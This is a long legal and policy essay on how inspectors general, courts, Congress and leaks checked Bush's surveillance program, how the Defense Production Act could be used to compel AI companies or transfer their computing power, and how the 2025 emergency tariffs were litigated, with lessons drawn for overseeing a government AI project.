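The NSA's inspector general began overseeing the program in August 2002, ten months after it started, according to a timeline from the inspector general's office. The office issued twelve reports between February 2003 and June 2008. It checked whether employees were obeying the president's order and found no evidence of intentional misuse.

The inspector general had much less opportunity to examine whether the order itself was lawful. In December 2003 he asked Addington for the legal opinions, and Addington's side replied that the request should come from Hayden. An inspector in a national AI project might similarly be able to confirm that everyone followed the safety rules, but be unable to see the evidence that the rules were adequate. The inspector might also fear dismissal, since President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general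 in 2025.

### The Justice Department refuses

Yoo left the department in May 2003. Jack Goldsmith, who later wrote in defense of these internal checks, became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October. He learned of the program only because another lawyer, Patrick Philbin, persuaded Addington to tell him. Goldsmith and Philbin concluded that Yoo's opinions misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing and that parts of the program had no legal basis. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed after the White House let him see the program in early 2004.

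Ashcroft agreed too on March 4, but he fell seriously ill the same day and Comey took over his duties. The current order was due to expire on March 11. At a meeting on March 9, Cheney warned Comey that refusing to approve a renewal would put thousands of lives at risk. Comey refused to approve it unless the White House changed the program.

On the evening of March 10, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and chief of staff Andrew Card took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey had rushed there first and was by the bed. According to Comey, Ashcroft told the visitors his legal objections, then said his views didn't matter because he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey.

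Bush renewed the program the next morning anyway. Gonzales signed the new order in the attorney general's place. It stated that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode any conflicting law, including FISA. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted letters of resignation. On March 12 Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush. In Comey's account, Bush seemed not to have heard the full objections. Five days later, Bush modified some of the program's activities and ended others.

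The collection of internet metadata was one of the parts that stopped. It stayed off for about four months, until the surveillance court approved it in July, according to a passage from the NSA draft in emptywheel's *Working Thread, NSA IG Report*. The other main parts continued. In May, Goldsmith and Philbin finished a new 108-page opinion that relied on Congress's September 2001 resolution authorizing military force.

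No law required the attorney general to sign the orders. Gonzales told the inspectors that the signature reassured the NSA and the private companies helping it, and would have political value if Congress or an inspector investigated. This gave the Justice Department some power over the White House. The senior officials' threat to resign gave it more, because so many departures eight months before an election could have exposed the program.

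But Comey didn't order the FBI to stop cooperating. Goldsmith had advised him that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, including the attorney general. The officials could only resign, and if Bush had let them and appointed more agreeable replacements, the program could have continued unchanged.

### The congressional leaders who knew

On October 25, 2001, Hayden and White House officials briefed the senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's intelligence committee. Those four and the two parties' leaders in the House and Senate are known as the Gang of Eight. Hayden told the inspectors that in many briefings over the years, no member of Congress ever suggested stopping the program.

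The members could not discuss what they heard with colleagues, staff or outside lawyers. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, told Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not evaluate the program, much less endorse it, if he could not consult anyone. He kept a sealed copy to prove that he had objected, but the letter had no visible effect.

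All eight leaders got an emergency briefing on March 10, 2004, a few hours before the hospital visit. Bush had called it to tell them about the dispute with the Justice Department, but nobody from the department was invited to explain its side. Gonzales later testified that the leaders agreed the program should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle denied this, and the inspectors didn't interview them to resolve the disagreement.

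In 1944, the Manhattan Project needed funding approval from the House leaders who knew about it. Bush's surveillance program was cheap enough to start with funds the executive branch already had, so the congressional leaders who disliked it had no funding to withhold. Members of Congress who were secretly briefed on a privately financed AI project would have similarly little control over its funding. They would also need technical advice even more than Rockefeller did, because they would have to judge whether a model was safe.

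### The surveillance court

Until January 2006, the government told only the presiding judge of the eleven-member Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about the program, first Royce Lamberth and then Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. They focused mostly on keeping information from the program out of ordinary warrant applications, since nobody had asked them to decide whether the program was legal.

After the March 2004 dispute, the government began moving the program under the court's authority. Between July 2004 and January 2007, it replaced the president's orders with four court orders, according to the classified version of the inspectors general's 2009 report. The judges heard only from government lawyers and accepted some surprising arguments, including that nearly every American's phone records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

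The court resisted once, in April 2007, when Judge Roger Vinson rejected the legal theory behind the order for intercepting content. His decision forced the NSA to meet stricter requirements. The administration went to Congress, which passed a temporary law in August that removed those requirements.

### The newspaper story and the 2008 law

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told the New York Times about the program in 2004. The newspaper held its story for more than a year after officials argued that publishing it would help terrorists. The story ran on December 16, 2005, and Bush confirmed part of it the next day.

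The story prompted other institutions to act. Thirty-nine members of Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, and he faxed their letter to the NSA's inspector general. In January the agency briefed nine judges of the surveillance court. The NSA had briefed members of Congress or their staff 17 times in the four years before the story, and it briefed them about 32 times in the 13 months after. In AI 2027, a leak in October 2027 leads to subpoenas just as quickly, so that part of the scenario is believable.

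Congress took until July 2008 to pass a lasting law, and the law gave the government most of what it wanted. Under Section 702 of the FISA Amendments Act, the NSA can collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target. The surveillance court approves the rules for this collection once a year. The targets don't have to be terrorists, and the five inspectors general concluded that the law allowed broader interception than the part of the program Bush had acknowledged. Congress also added some limits, such as requiring a court order to target an American abroad.

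The law also protected the phone companies that had helped. Their customers had filed some 40 lawsuits, and judges had to dismiss these if the attorney general certified that the companies had received written assurances the program was lawful. An appeals court upheld this immunity in 2011. The immunity may have been fair to companies that trusted the government after a terrorist attack. But an AI company deciding whether to help with a project of doubtful legality could reasonably expect Congress to grant it similar protection afterward.

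### Why the lawsuits failed

People who sued the government had to overcome the state secrets privilege, which comes mainly from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, who therefore ruled for the widows.

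The Supreme Court reversed the decision 6 to 3 without reading the accident report. It held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and that a judge must accept the claim if disclosure would create a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If that danger is clear from the circumstances, the judge should not insist on reading the document.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own instructions required, but contained no details of the secret equipment. The families asked to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, partly because the Air Force might honestly have thought that details about the plane and its mission were sensitive. The Air Force may have believed this, but the privilege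 also kept the widows from proving negligence.

*ACLU v. NSA* failed because of the privilege and the rule on standing. The ACLU sued in January 2006 on behalf of journalists, scholars and lawyers who often talked to people in the Middle East. In August a federal judge in Detroit, Anna Diggs Taylor, ruled that the program was illegal and ordered the government to stop it. An appeals court suspended her order, and in July 2007 it dismissed the case 2 to 1. None of the plaintiffs could show that the NSA had intercepted their calls, and the privilege kept them from finding out.

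One charity, the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation in Oregon, did have evidence of surveillance. In 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally gave its lawyers a secret document that apparently showed the government had listened to their calls. The FBI took the document back, and an appeals court ruled that the charity couldn't use it, even from memory. The charity still won in 2010 with public evidence, but lost on appeal in 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed such suits for damages against the government.

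In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court made it even harder to show standing. Human-rights groups, lawyers and journalists had challenged the 2008 law on the day Bush signed it. They argued that the NSA was likely to intercept their calls and that they were already paying for flights to meet clients in person. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that the threatened harm had to be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid harm they only fear.

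The government had assured the justices that someone else could challenge the law, because prosecutors would tell defendants when they used evidence from this surveillance. Prosecutors had not been doing so, and started only later that year.

Anyone suing to stop a secret AI project would face the same rules. If the project could cause a disaster but hadn't yet, the government would say that the harm was speculative. An engineer might have documents showing otherwise, but the charity's experience suggests that a judge might not let the plaintiffs use them.

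### What the 2013 leaks changed

In June 2013, about three months after *Clapper*, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The first was a secret court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records every day. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, which finally gave it standing, and it sued within a week. Later that month the press published the NSA inspector general's draft history of the program, which the ACLU now hosts as *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013). The Justice Department's inspector general acknowledged that much of the fuller joint report became public only after the New York Times sued for it.

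On May 7, 2015, an appeals court in New York ruled unanimously that the Patriot Act did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records. Government lawyers had argued that Congress approved the collection by renewing the act in 2010 and 2011, after the surveillance court had interpreted the act as allowing it. The judges answered that Congress could not have endorsed a secret interpretation that the public, and probably many members, knew nothing about. The ruling would be a useful precedent for challenging a secret AI project if the government claimed that Congress had silently consented to it.

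The judges let the collection continue because Congress was about to decide the matter. The USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on June 2, ended bulk collection after a six-month transition. Phone companies would keep the records, and the government would need the surveillance court's approval to request those connected to a specific target. The act also let that court hear from outside lawyers and required the government to release the court's important opinions. The NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk that November, 14 years after it started.

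### Correction or ratification?

In Goldsmith's view, the program shows internal and external checks working together. Government lawyers rejected a bad legal theory, the press exposed the program, and Congress debated it and passed a law that gave judges a role. By 2008 the president was relying on a statute instead of defying one. Court supervision has mattered since, because judges have repeatedly found violations and made the agencies fix them.

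Posner and Vermeule would see the same events as support for their theory, because the executive acted first and the surveillance court and Congress then approved most of what it had done. The inspectors had trouble identifying the program's benefits. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, but by then Congress had written much of the program into law.

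Surveillance under Section 702 had nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year by 2026, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The law expired on June 12, 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. The surveillance continued because the court had approved another year of it in March. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a renewal, in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

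The court's March opinion also objected to tools that let analysts search for Americans' messages without the required approvals. The law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary by September 13, but the government had published neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The public therefore didn't know what the judge had found while Congress was considering whether to renew the law. In mid-November Congress still hadn't decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

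It seems more accurate to say that the interception of content was ratified and the collection of phone records was corrected, although the correction took 14 years. Goldsmith's account is most convincing about legality. Legality matters a lot for surveillance, since people objected partly because the president was breaking the law, but a dangerous AI model would be just as dangerous after Congress had authorized it.

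The Justice Department got results quickly once its leaders objected, which is the most encouraging part of the record for an AI project. Bush changed the program eight days after Comey refused to approve it, faster than the courts acted in the steel case. But two years passed before a lawyer willing to question Yoo's work learned that the program existed. An AI project might therefore get a useful objection in time if skeptical lawyers and engineers had access from the first week and the project's leaders couldn't simply replace them.

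## The Defense Production Act and AI companies

President Bush's surveillance program rested mainly on his own claim of power, but a president who wanted to use AI companies' computers could start from a statute. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could put military orders ahead of civilian ones, direct scarce supplies and pay companies to expand. In AI 2027, officials plan to use the Act to move five companies' computing power to a sixth. The Act's text offers good support for some steps in that plan and none for others.

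### What the Act contains today

The original Act had seven titles. In 1953 Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The other four expired, ending the president's powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer loans.

The president's power to compel companies comes from Title I. Under the U.S. Code (2023), he can require "any person he finds to be capable" to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and to perform it before other work. He also has the power of allocation, which lets him decide who can use materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. Congress added services to that list in 1991, which helps the government today because much computing power is sold as a service.

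Neither power requires a war or a declared emergency, and the Act defines national defense to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Act's limits are narrow. Title I doesn't cover employment contracts. Before using it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, so the main deterrent is the prison term its executives could face.

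Most priority orders are routine. The Pentagon places about 300,000 a year under the Commerce Department's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, and a contractor that receives one must pass the priority on to its suppliers.

Title III funds companies through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The president must notify Congress before lending more than $50 million, and purchases or subsidies above that amount need an act of Congress. But he can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that presidents have done so with some regularity. Title III doesn't mention buying shares, but in July 2025 the Pentagon used it to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a mining company, and was set to become the company's largest shareholder. A government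 that wanted influence over an AI company could try the same thing, and the company might welcome it.

Title VII contains the rules for carrying out the rest of the Act. The government can demand whatever information it considers necessary to administer the Act, but must keep most of it confidential. Companies can make "voluntary agreements" to cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The Act also protects companies from liability for obeying its orders. Regulations under the Act are exempt from the ordinary procedure for federal rulemaking, although agencies must usually allow 30 days for public comment. This exemption doesn't cover the separate provisions that let people challenge an agency's decision in court.

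Congress learns less about Title I than about Title III. An interagency committee reports on Title I once a year, so legislators might read about an order for computing power months after the training run ended. Congress once told the president to appoint an executive director for this committee, but no president did.

### A power that expires

Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. The current deadline is December 11, 2026. Congress extended it from September 30 with one sentence in a stopgap funding bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it became law on September 2.

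The Defense Production Act's expiry dates give Congress more leverage than it has over most emergency powers. Ending a declared emergency can take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but Title I lapses if either chamber fails to renew it. A Congress worried about an AI project could demand limits as a condition of renewal.

Few members of Congress want the Act to lapse, because a lapse would also affect missiles and ships. Congress usually renews the Act as part of a larger bill, as it did in September, so members rarely vote on the Act itself. The Act did lapse in October and November 2025, and from October 1990 to August 1991. The earlier lapse covered the whole Gulf War, when the Pentagon relied on a narrower priority power in the Selective Service Act.

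In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would be weaker than it sounds, since the president declares national emergencies. The bill would also set up a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense.

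Four sections of the Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Two of them, the protection from liability and the provision for voluntary agreements, help companies cooperate. The power to compel companies is not among the four, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

### From ventilators to munitions

On March 18, 2020, five days after declaring an emergency over COVID-19, President Trump gave the health secretary his Title I powers over medical supplies. Nine days later he told the secretary to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. The government also kept masks and other scarce equipment in the country under the allocation power, which it had barely used since the Korean War. Congress later added $10 billion for pandemic work under the Act.

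The government ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which it didn't ordinarily make. GM had already agreed to make them with a smaller company and never challenged the order, so no judge had to decide whether the government could have forced it. The case therefore sets no legal precedent for ordering an AI company to build something new.

President Biden applied the Act to AI in October 2023. His executive order used the information powers in Title VII to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, their protection of the models' files, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reporting requirement had been the government's main legal source of information about dangerous models, but Congress did not vote on creating or ending it.

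In June 2026 Trump used the Act to let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth arrange voluntary agreements among weapons companies, because the war with Iran had used up many of the military's missiles. The department wanted the companies' collective advice on problems in their supply chains, a Pentagon official explains in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The agreements let the companies collaborate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI laboratories could use a similar agreement to share computing power or safety test results.

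Four months later, on October 22, Trump found that producing and refining petroleum was essential to national defense, which made them eligible for Title III funding, as Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported. Grabow (2026) complains in the Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act* that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under both parties. That seems a fair description of Title III, but presidents have been more cautious with Title I, especially with allocation.

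### Could the government demand a model without its limits?

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. No court has decided whether the Act would have allowed this. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the government asks for.

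Nobody disputes that the government could use Title I to make an AI company fill the Pentagon's orders before other customers' orders for the same product. The dispute is over whether the government could also use it to get the same model without the restrictions in the company's contract.

Government lawyers would argue that this is still the same product because the model's files and abilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. They would rely mainly on the allocation power. If the president can allocate a service "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, he can arguably set conditions that the seller dislikes.

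The company would answer that its restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted model. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support this, because they let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. But the department, which reports to the president, can override both exceptions.

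Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favors the government. The company may have a stronger reply than he allows, because the same regulations reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders can't solve, and Claude was not in short supply. The Pentagon could already buy it but objected to the terms. The government's best response is that the statute mentions scarcity only for materials in the civilian market, so the regulations are stricter than the law requires.

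Forcing a company to retrain a model would be harder to justify. A contract restricts the customer, but training affects how the model behaves for anyone who runs it, so a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Government lawyers could still cite some of the Act's text. Title I covers anyone "capable" of performing a contract, which doesn't obviously limit orders to what a company already sells, and the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

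Federal agencies have claimed the power to order products a company doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, disagrees, and Rozenshtein cites him at length. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and it didn't. Judges might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they expect a statute to use clear language if it grants vast power. The doctrine is weaker here than in most cases, because Congress plainly meant the Act to let presidents direct industry.

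The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that it wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, but the Defense Production Act would give the government a firmer basis. An AI company could also argue that its training decisions are expression protected by the First Amendment. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected speech, but it hasn't extended that to training a model.

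A court would probably uphold an order for priority access and reject an order to retrain the model. It could rule either way on the order Hegseth most likely had in mind, which was to supply the existing model without its contractual limits.

### The Act as a threat

A company that refused an order would face criminal penalties. Bullock expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The government would have the model while the judge considered the request.

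The government may never need to issue the order. Baker observes that having a possible power is sometimes enough leverage to get a result "without invoking the law". Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim issued a statement objecting to the threat. Warren accused the administration of trying to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). But Congress had no order to examine, and no judge had a case.

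A more recent report, if true, shows officials considering a much more aggressive use of the Act. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on November 12, 2026, after a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on November 23. The Washington Post then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the Act to pressure the board into taking Huang back (Tom's Hardware, *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*). One of the three suggested that the government could make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would have cut its profits.

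The Pentagon told reporters that the conversations "never happened", Sharma reports in *‘Never happened’*. It is unclear whether anyone mentioned the idea to Trump or Nvidia. Other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the Post, so they add little evidence.

Nothing in the Act lets a president choose a company's chief executive. Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the Act at the American Enterprise Institute, said it also doesn't support tying up Nvidia in government contracts for this purpose. But a priority order for chips looks ordinary on paper, which makes it hard for a judge to recognize the misuse. Nvidia could have argued that the stated reason was a pretext, as opponents of a citizenship question on the census successfully did in 2019. But it would have had to sue the government that controls its export licenses, and its board apparently wanted Huang back anyway.

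### Moving five companies' computers to a sixth

No single clause of the Defense Production Act covers the whole transfer planned in AI 2027, so a lawyer would have to divide the transfer into steps and find legal authority for each.

The president would begin by finding that the transfer promotes the national defense. This step is the safest from legal challenge, because the Act defines national defense broadly, OpenBrain already has a Pentagon contract in the story, and judges rarely second-guess a president on such a finding.

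Next, OpenBrain needs computing time. The simplest method would be for the Pentagon to attach a priority rating to its contract with OpenBrain. OpenBrain would use the rating when it bought what it needed to fulfill the contract, and any rival that rents out computing power would have to serve it before other customers. The Act's text and decades of practice support this. OpenBrain would pay the usual price, though, and could order only as much as the contract required. A rival that keeps all its chips for its own research could argue that it doesn't supply computing services.

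The government would need the allocation power to reach those chips. The Act's wording covers chips as materials, running them as a service, and data centers as facilities. The Commerce Department's regulations give diverting facilities from one purpose to another as an example of an allocation order. The government could probably use this power to benefit a private company, because it allocated aluminum and copper among private manufacturers during the Korean War.

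But the regulations also require the government to spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Taking nearly everything from five companies to benefit their main competitor would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. The Commerce Department could rewrite the regulations, but Title I requires it to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure, which normally takes months. The department could skip the public comment period if it had good cause, but the companies could challenge its reasons.

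Since the requisition power in Title II expired, nothing in the Act's text has supported making OpenBrain the owner of the data centers. The government might argue that Title I's power to allocate facilities "to such extent" as necessary lets it allocate all of them permanently. The owners would reply that deciding who uses a building is different from deciding who owns it, and that Congress wouldn't have needed Title II if Title I already covered requisition. The owners should win, and the lapse of Title II would also help them under Justice Jackson's test from the steel case.

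In the slowdown ending, the president also closes the rivals' advanced projects. An allocation order can stop a company from using particular machines in a particular way, which might end a project by leaving it without computers. A ban on doing the research on any machines would be hard to describe as an allocation.

Title I excludes employment contracts, so the president couldn't order the rivals' engineers to work for OpenBrain. He might have a better claim to the rivals' models and methods, since the Act's definition of materials includes some technical information. But that part of the definition concerns information needed to use other materials, and stretching it to cover a laboratory's most valuable secrets would invite a lawsuit.

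### Compensation and injunctions

The just compensation the government owes under the Fifth Amendment depends on what it takes. Under a priority order, the contract price is normally the compensation. If the government takes over a data center temporarily, it owes roughly the rent the center would have earned. If it takes the center permanently, it owes the market value.

The owners could also seek compensation for ground the company lost to competitors while the government controlled it. They could argue by analogy from a 1949 Supreme Court case about a commercial laundry in Omaha, which the Army took over during the Second World War and ran for more than three years. The Court held that the laundry's owner was entitled to rent and possibly to compensation for the customers it had lost in that time. An AI company would probably recover little for its lost position, because courts base compensation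 on the property's market value and tend to reject claims for speculative profits.

The rivals' customers would do worse. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, including steel that another company had contracted to buy at a good price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed the buyer nothing. A hospital or startup that lost its rented computing power would be in a similar position.

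Congress wouldn't necessarily have to approve the cost, even if it ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, because the Treasury pays most court judgments against the government from a permanent fund that needs no new vote. Congress's control over spending, usually its strongest check, would therefore be of little use here.

The right to compensation also makes it harder to stop a transfer. Owners generally bring large compensation claims in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and has no general power to halt a government program. Other federal courts usually won't block a lawful taking if the owner can get paid afterward. To stop a transfer, the companies would therefore have to argue that it was unlawful, as the steel companies did, rather than that it was unfair or that the government paid too little.

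A judge who agreed with them could still allow some steps and block others. The most likely result is a partial injunction that would let OpenBrain keep buying computing time under priority orders but bar the government from transferring ownership of the data centers or diverting all of a company's machines. OpenBrain would then get less computing power than planned, though perhaps enough to keep its lead.

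### If the companies agree

If the owners agree, as they do in AI 2027, nobody has lost property unwillingly, so the obvious plaintiffs have no viable claim. Customers and competitors might still want to sue, but the Defense Production Act leaves most of them without a viable claim too.

A company isn't liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid, according to the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019). A company that wanted to join the project could therefore ask the government for an order to do so, and its customers would have trouble recovering damages.

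Courts have sometimes read this protection broadly. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines because military work came first. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. An appeals court overturned the award in 1976, holding that the government's informal requests for priority could excuse the delays just as formal orders could.

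More recent rulings suggest that companies should get the order in writing. Tyson Foods, a meat producer, tried to move lawsuits over workers' COVID-19 deaths into federal court by arguing that it had kept its plants open at the government's direction. Appeals courts found that officials had encouraged it to stay open but hadn't ordered it to. The protection also doesn't guarantee that the government will cover a company's costs if it is sued. Chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory orders settled with sick veterans for $180 million, and in 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two of them. If a model built under an order caused a disaster, its developer might likewise have to pay for its own defense and any settlement.

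If the six companies pooled their computers under an approved voluntary agreement, they would have a defense against antitrust suits for what they did to carry it out. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no less anti-competitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. This is a real condition, but the president appoints the attorney general, who decides whether the agreement meets it.

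A smaller AI company that the six had left out might be the best remaining plaintiff. It could show that it had lost customers or access to chips, and argue that the agreement went beyond what the attorney general had approved. Even if it won, a judge would probably order the six to let it join or to compensate it, rather than to stop training.

Congress couldn't count on the December 11 expiry of Title I to prevent this. If Title I lapsed, the president could no longer order an unwilling company to hand over computing time, but the six companies could still pool their machines because the section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date.

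## The emergency tariffs of 2025 and the National Emergencies Act

Most of the Defense Production Act lapses if Congress does nothing, but a national emergency can continue for decades unless the president ends it or Congress has the votes to override a veto. In 2025 President Trump used emergency declarations to impose tariffs (taxes on imports) on goods from nearly every country. A court ruled against him within two months of the broadest tariffs, but importers kept paying for almost nine months after the ruling.

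### How an emergency starts and ends

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency by signing a proclamation or an executive order, publishing it and sending it to Congress. The Act doesn't define an emergency. A declaration activates only specific powers that Congress has put in other laws, and the president must name the ones he is using. The Brennan Center's count of these powers has risen from 123 in 2018 to 137.

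A national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents routinely do. The one President Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis is still in force.

Under the original National Emergencies Act, majorities in both chambers of Congress could end an emergency without the president's approval. The Supreme Court made that impossible in June 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and immigration officials let him remain because deportation would have caused him extreme hardship. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such decisions, and the House canceled his. The Court ruled 7 to 2 that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The same reasoning applied to the National Emergencies Act, so in 1985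 Congress amended it to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

If every member votes, passing a resolution to end an emergency takes 218 representatives and 51 senators, and overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. A president who wants to keep the emergency therefore needs the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Congress tried twice to end the border-wall emergency of 2019, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions. The attempts to override his vetoes fell 38 votes short in the House in March and seven short in the Senate in October. Congress has ended only one emergency by joint resolution, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. President Biden signed that resolution, but he had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

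### From the first tariffs to the Supreme Court

Trump based his tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. The president can then investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Presidents have invoked IEEPA more than 70 times, usually to impose sanctions, but no president had used it for tariffs before.

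On February 1, 2025, Trump ordered tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China, citing illegal drugs. On April 2 he declared trade deficits an emergency too, and ordered tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of them. A week later, after several increases, most Chinese goods faced a total rate of 145 percent.

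Standing was easy to show, because importers pay tariffs directly. V.O.S. Selections, a wine importer, and four other small businesses sued on April 14 in the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes. Twelve states brought a similar suit there. Two makers of educational toys, Learning Resources and hand2mind, sued in Washington on April 22, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

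The trade court ruled on May 28 that the tariffs were illegal and gave the government ten days to stop collecting them. An appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and on June 10 it extended the suspension until it could decide the appeal. Government lawyers had argued that the plaintiffs would lose little by waiting, because they would get refunds with interest if they won, while stopping the tariffs would disrupt trade negotiations. A judge in Washington also ruled for two toy companies that had sued, but his order protected only them, and he put it on hold.

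The toy companies asked the Supreme Court in June to take their case early. The Court refused to speed up its consideration of the request in a one-sentence order on June 20 (*Order List*, 2025). On August 29 the appeals court ruled 7 to 4 that the tariffs were illegal, but it left them in force so that the government could appeal. The Supreme Court agreed on September 9 to hear both cases quickly, heard arguments on November 5, and ruled on February 20, 2026.

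The importers won in every court, but the tariffs stayed in force for 268 days after the trade court's decision. The steel case took 55 days in all, and the Supreme Court forbade a wage increase while that case was pending. The importers got no such protection, and Trump kept changing the rates during their case.

### Why the tariffs were illegal

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered in the main opinion that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that the government couldn't name any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. IEEPA also lets presidents regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading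 would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine and found no clear language granting such a vast power. They refused to make an exception to the doctrine for emergencies or foreign affairs. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

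Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. An appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 tariffs under an older law with the same wording, and Congress reused that wording in IEEPA two years after the ruling. Kavanaugh also thought it odd to let a president ban a country's goods but not tax them. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money for the Treasury.

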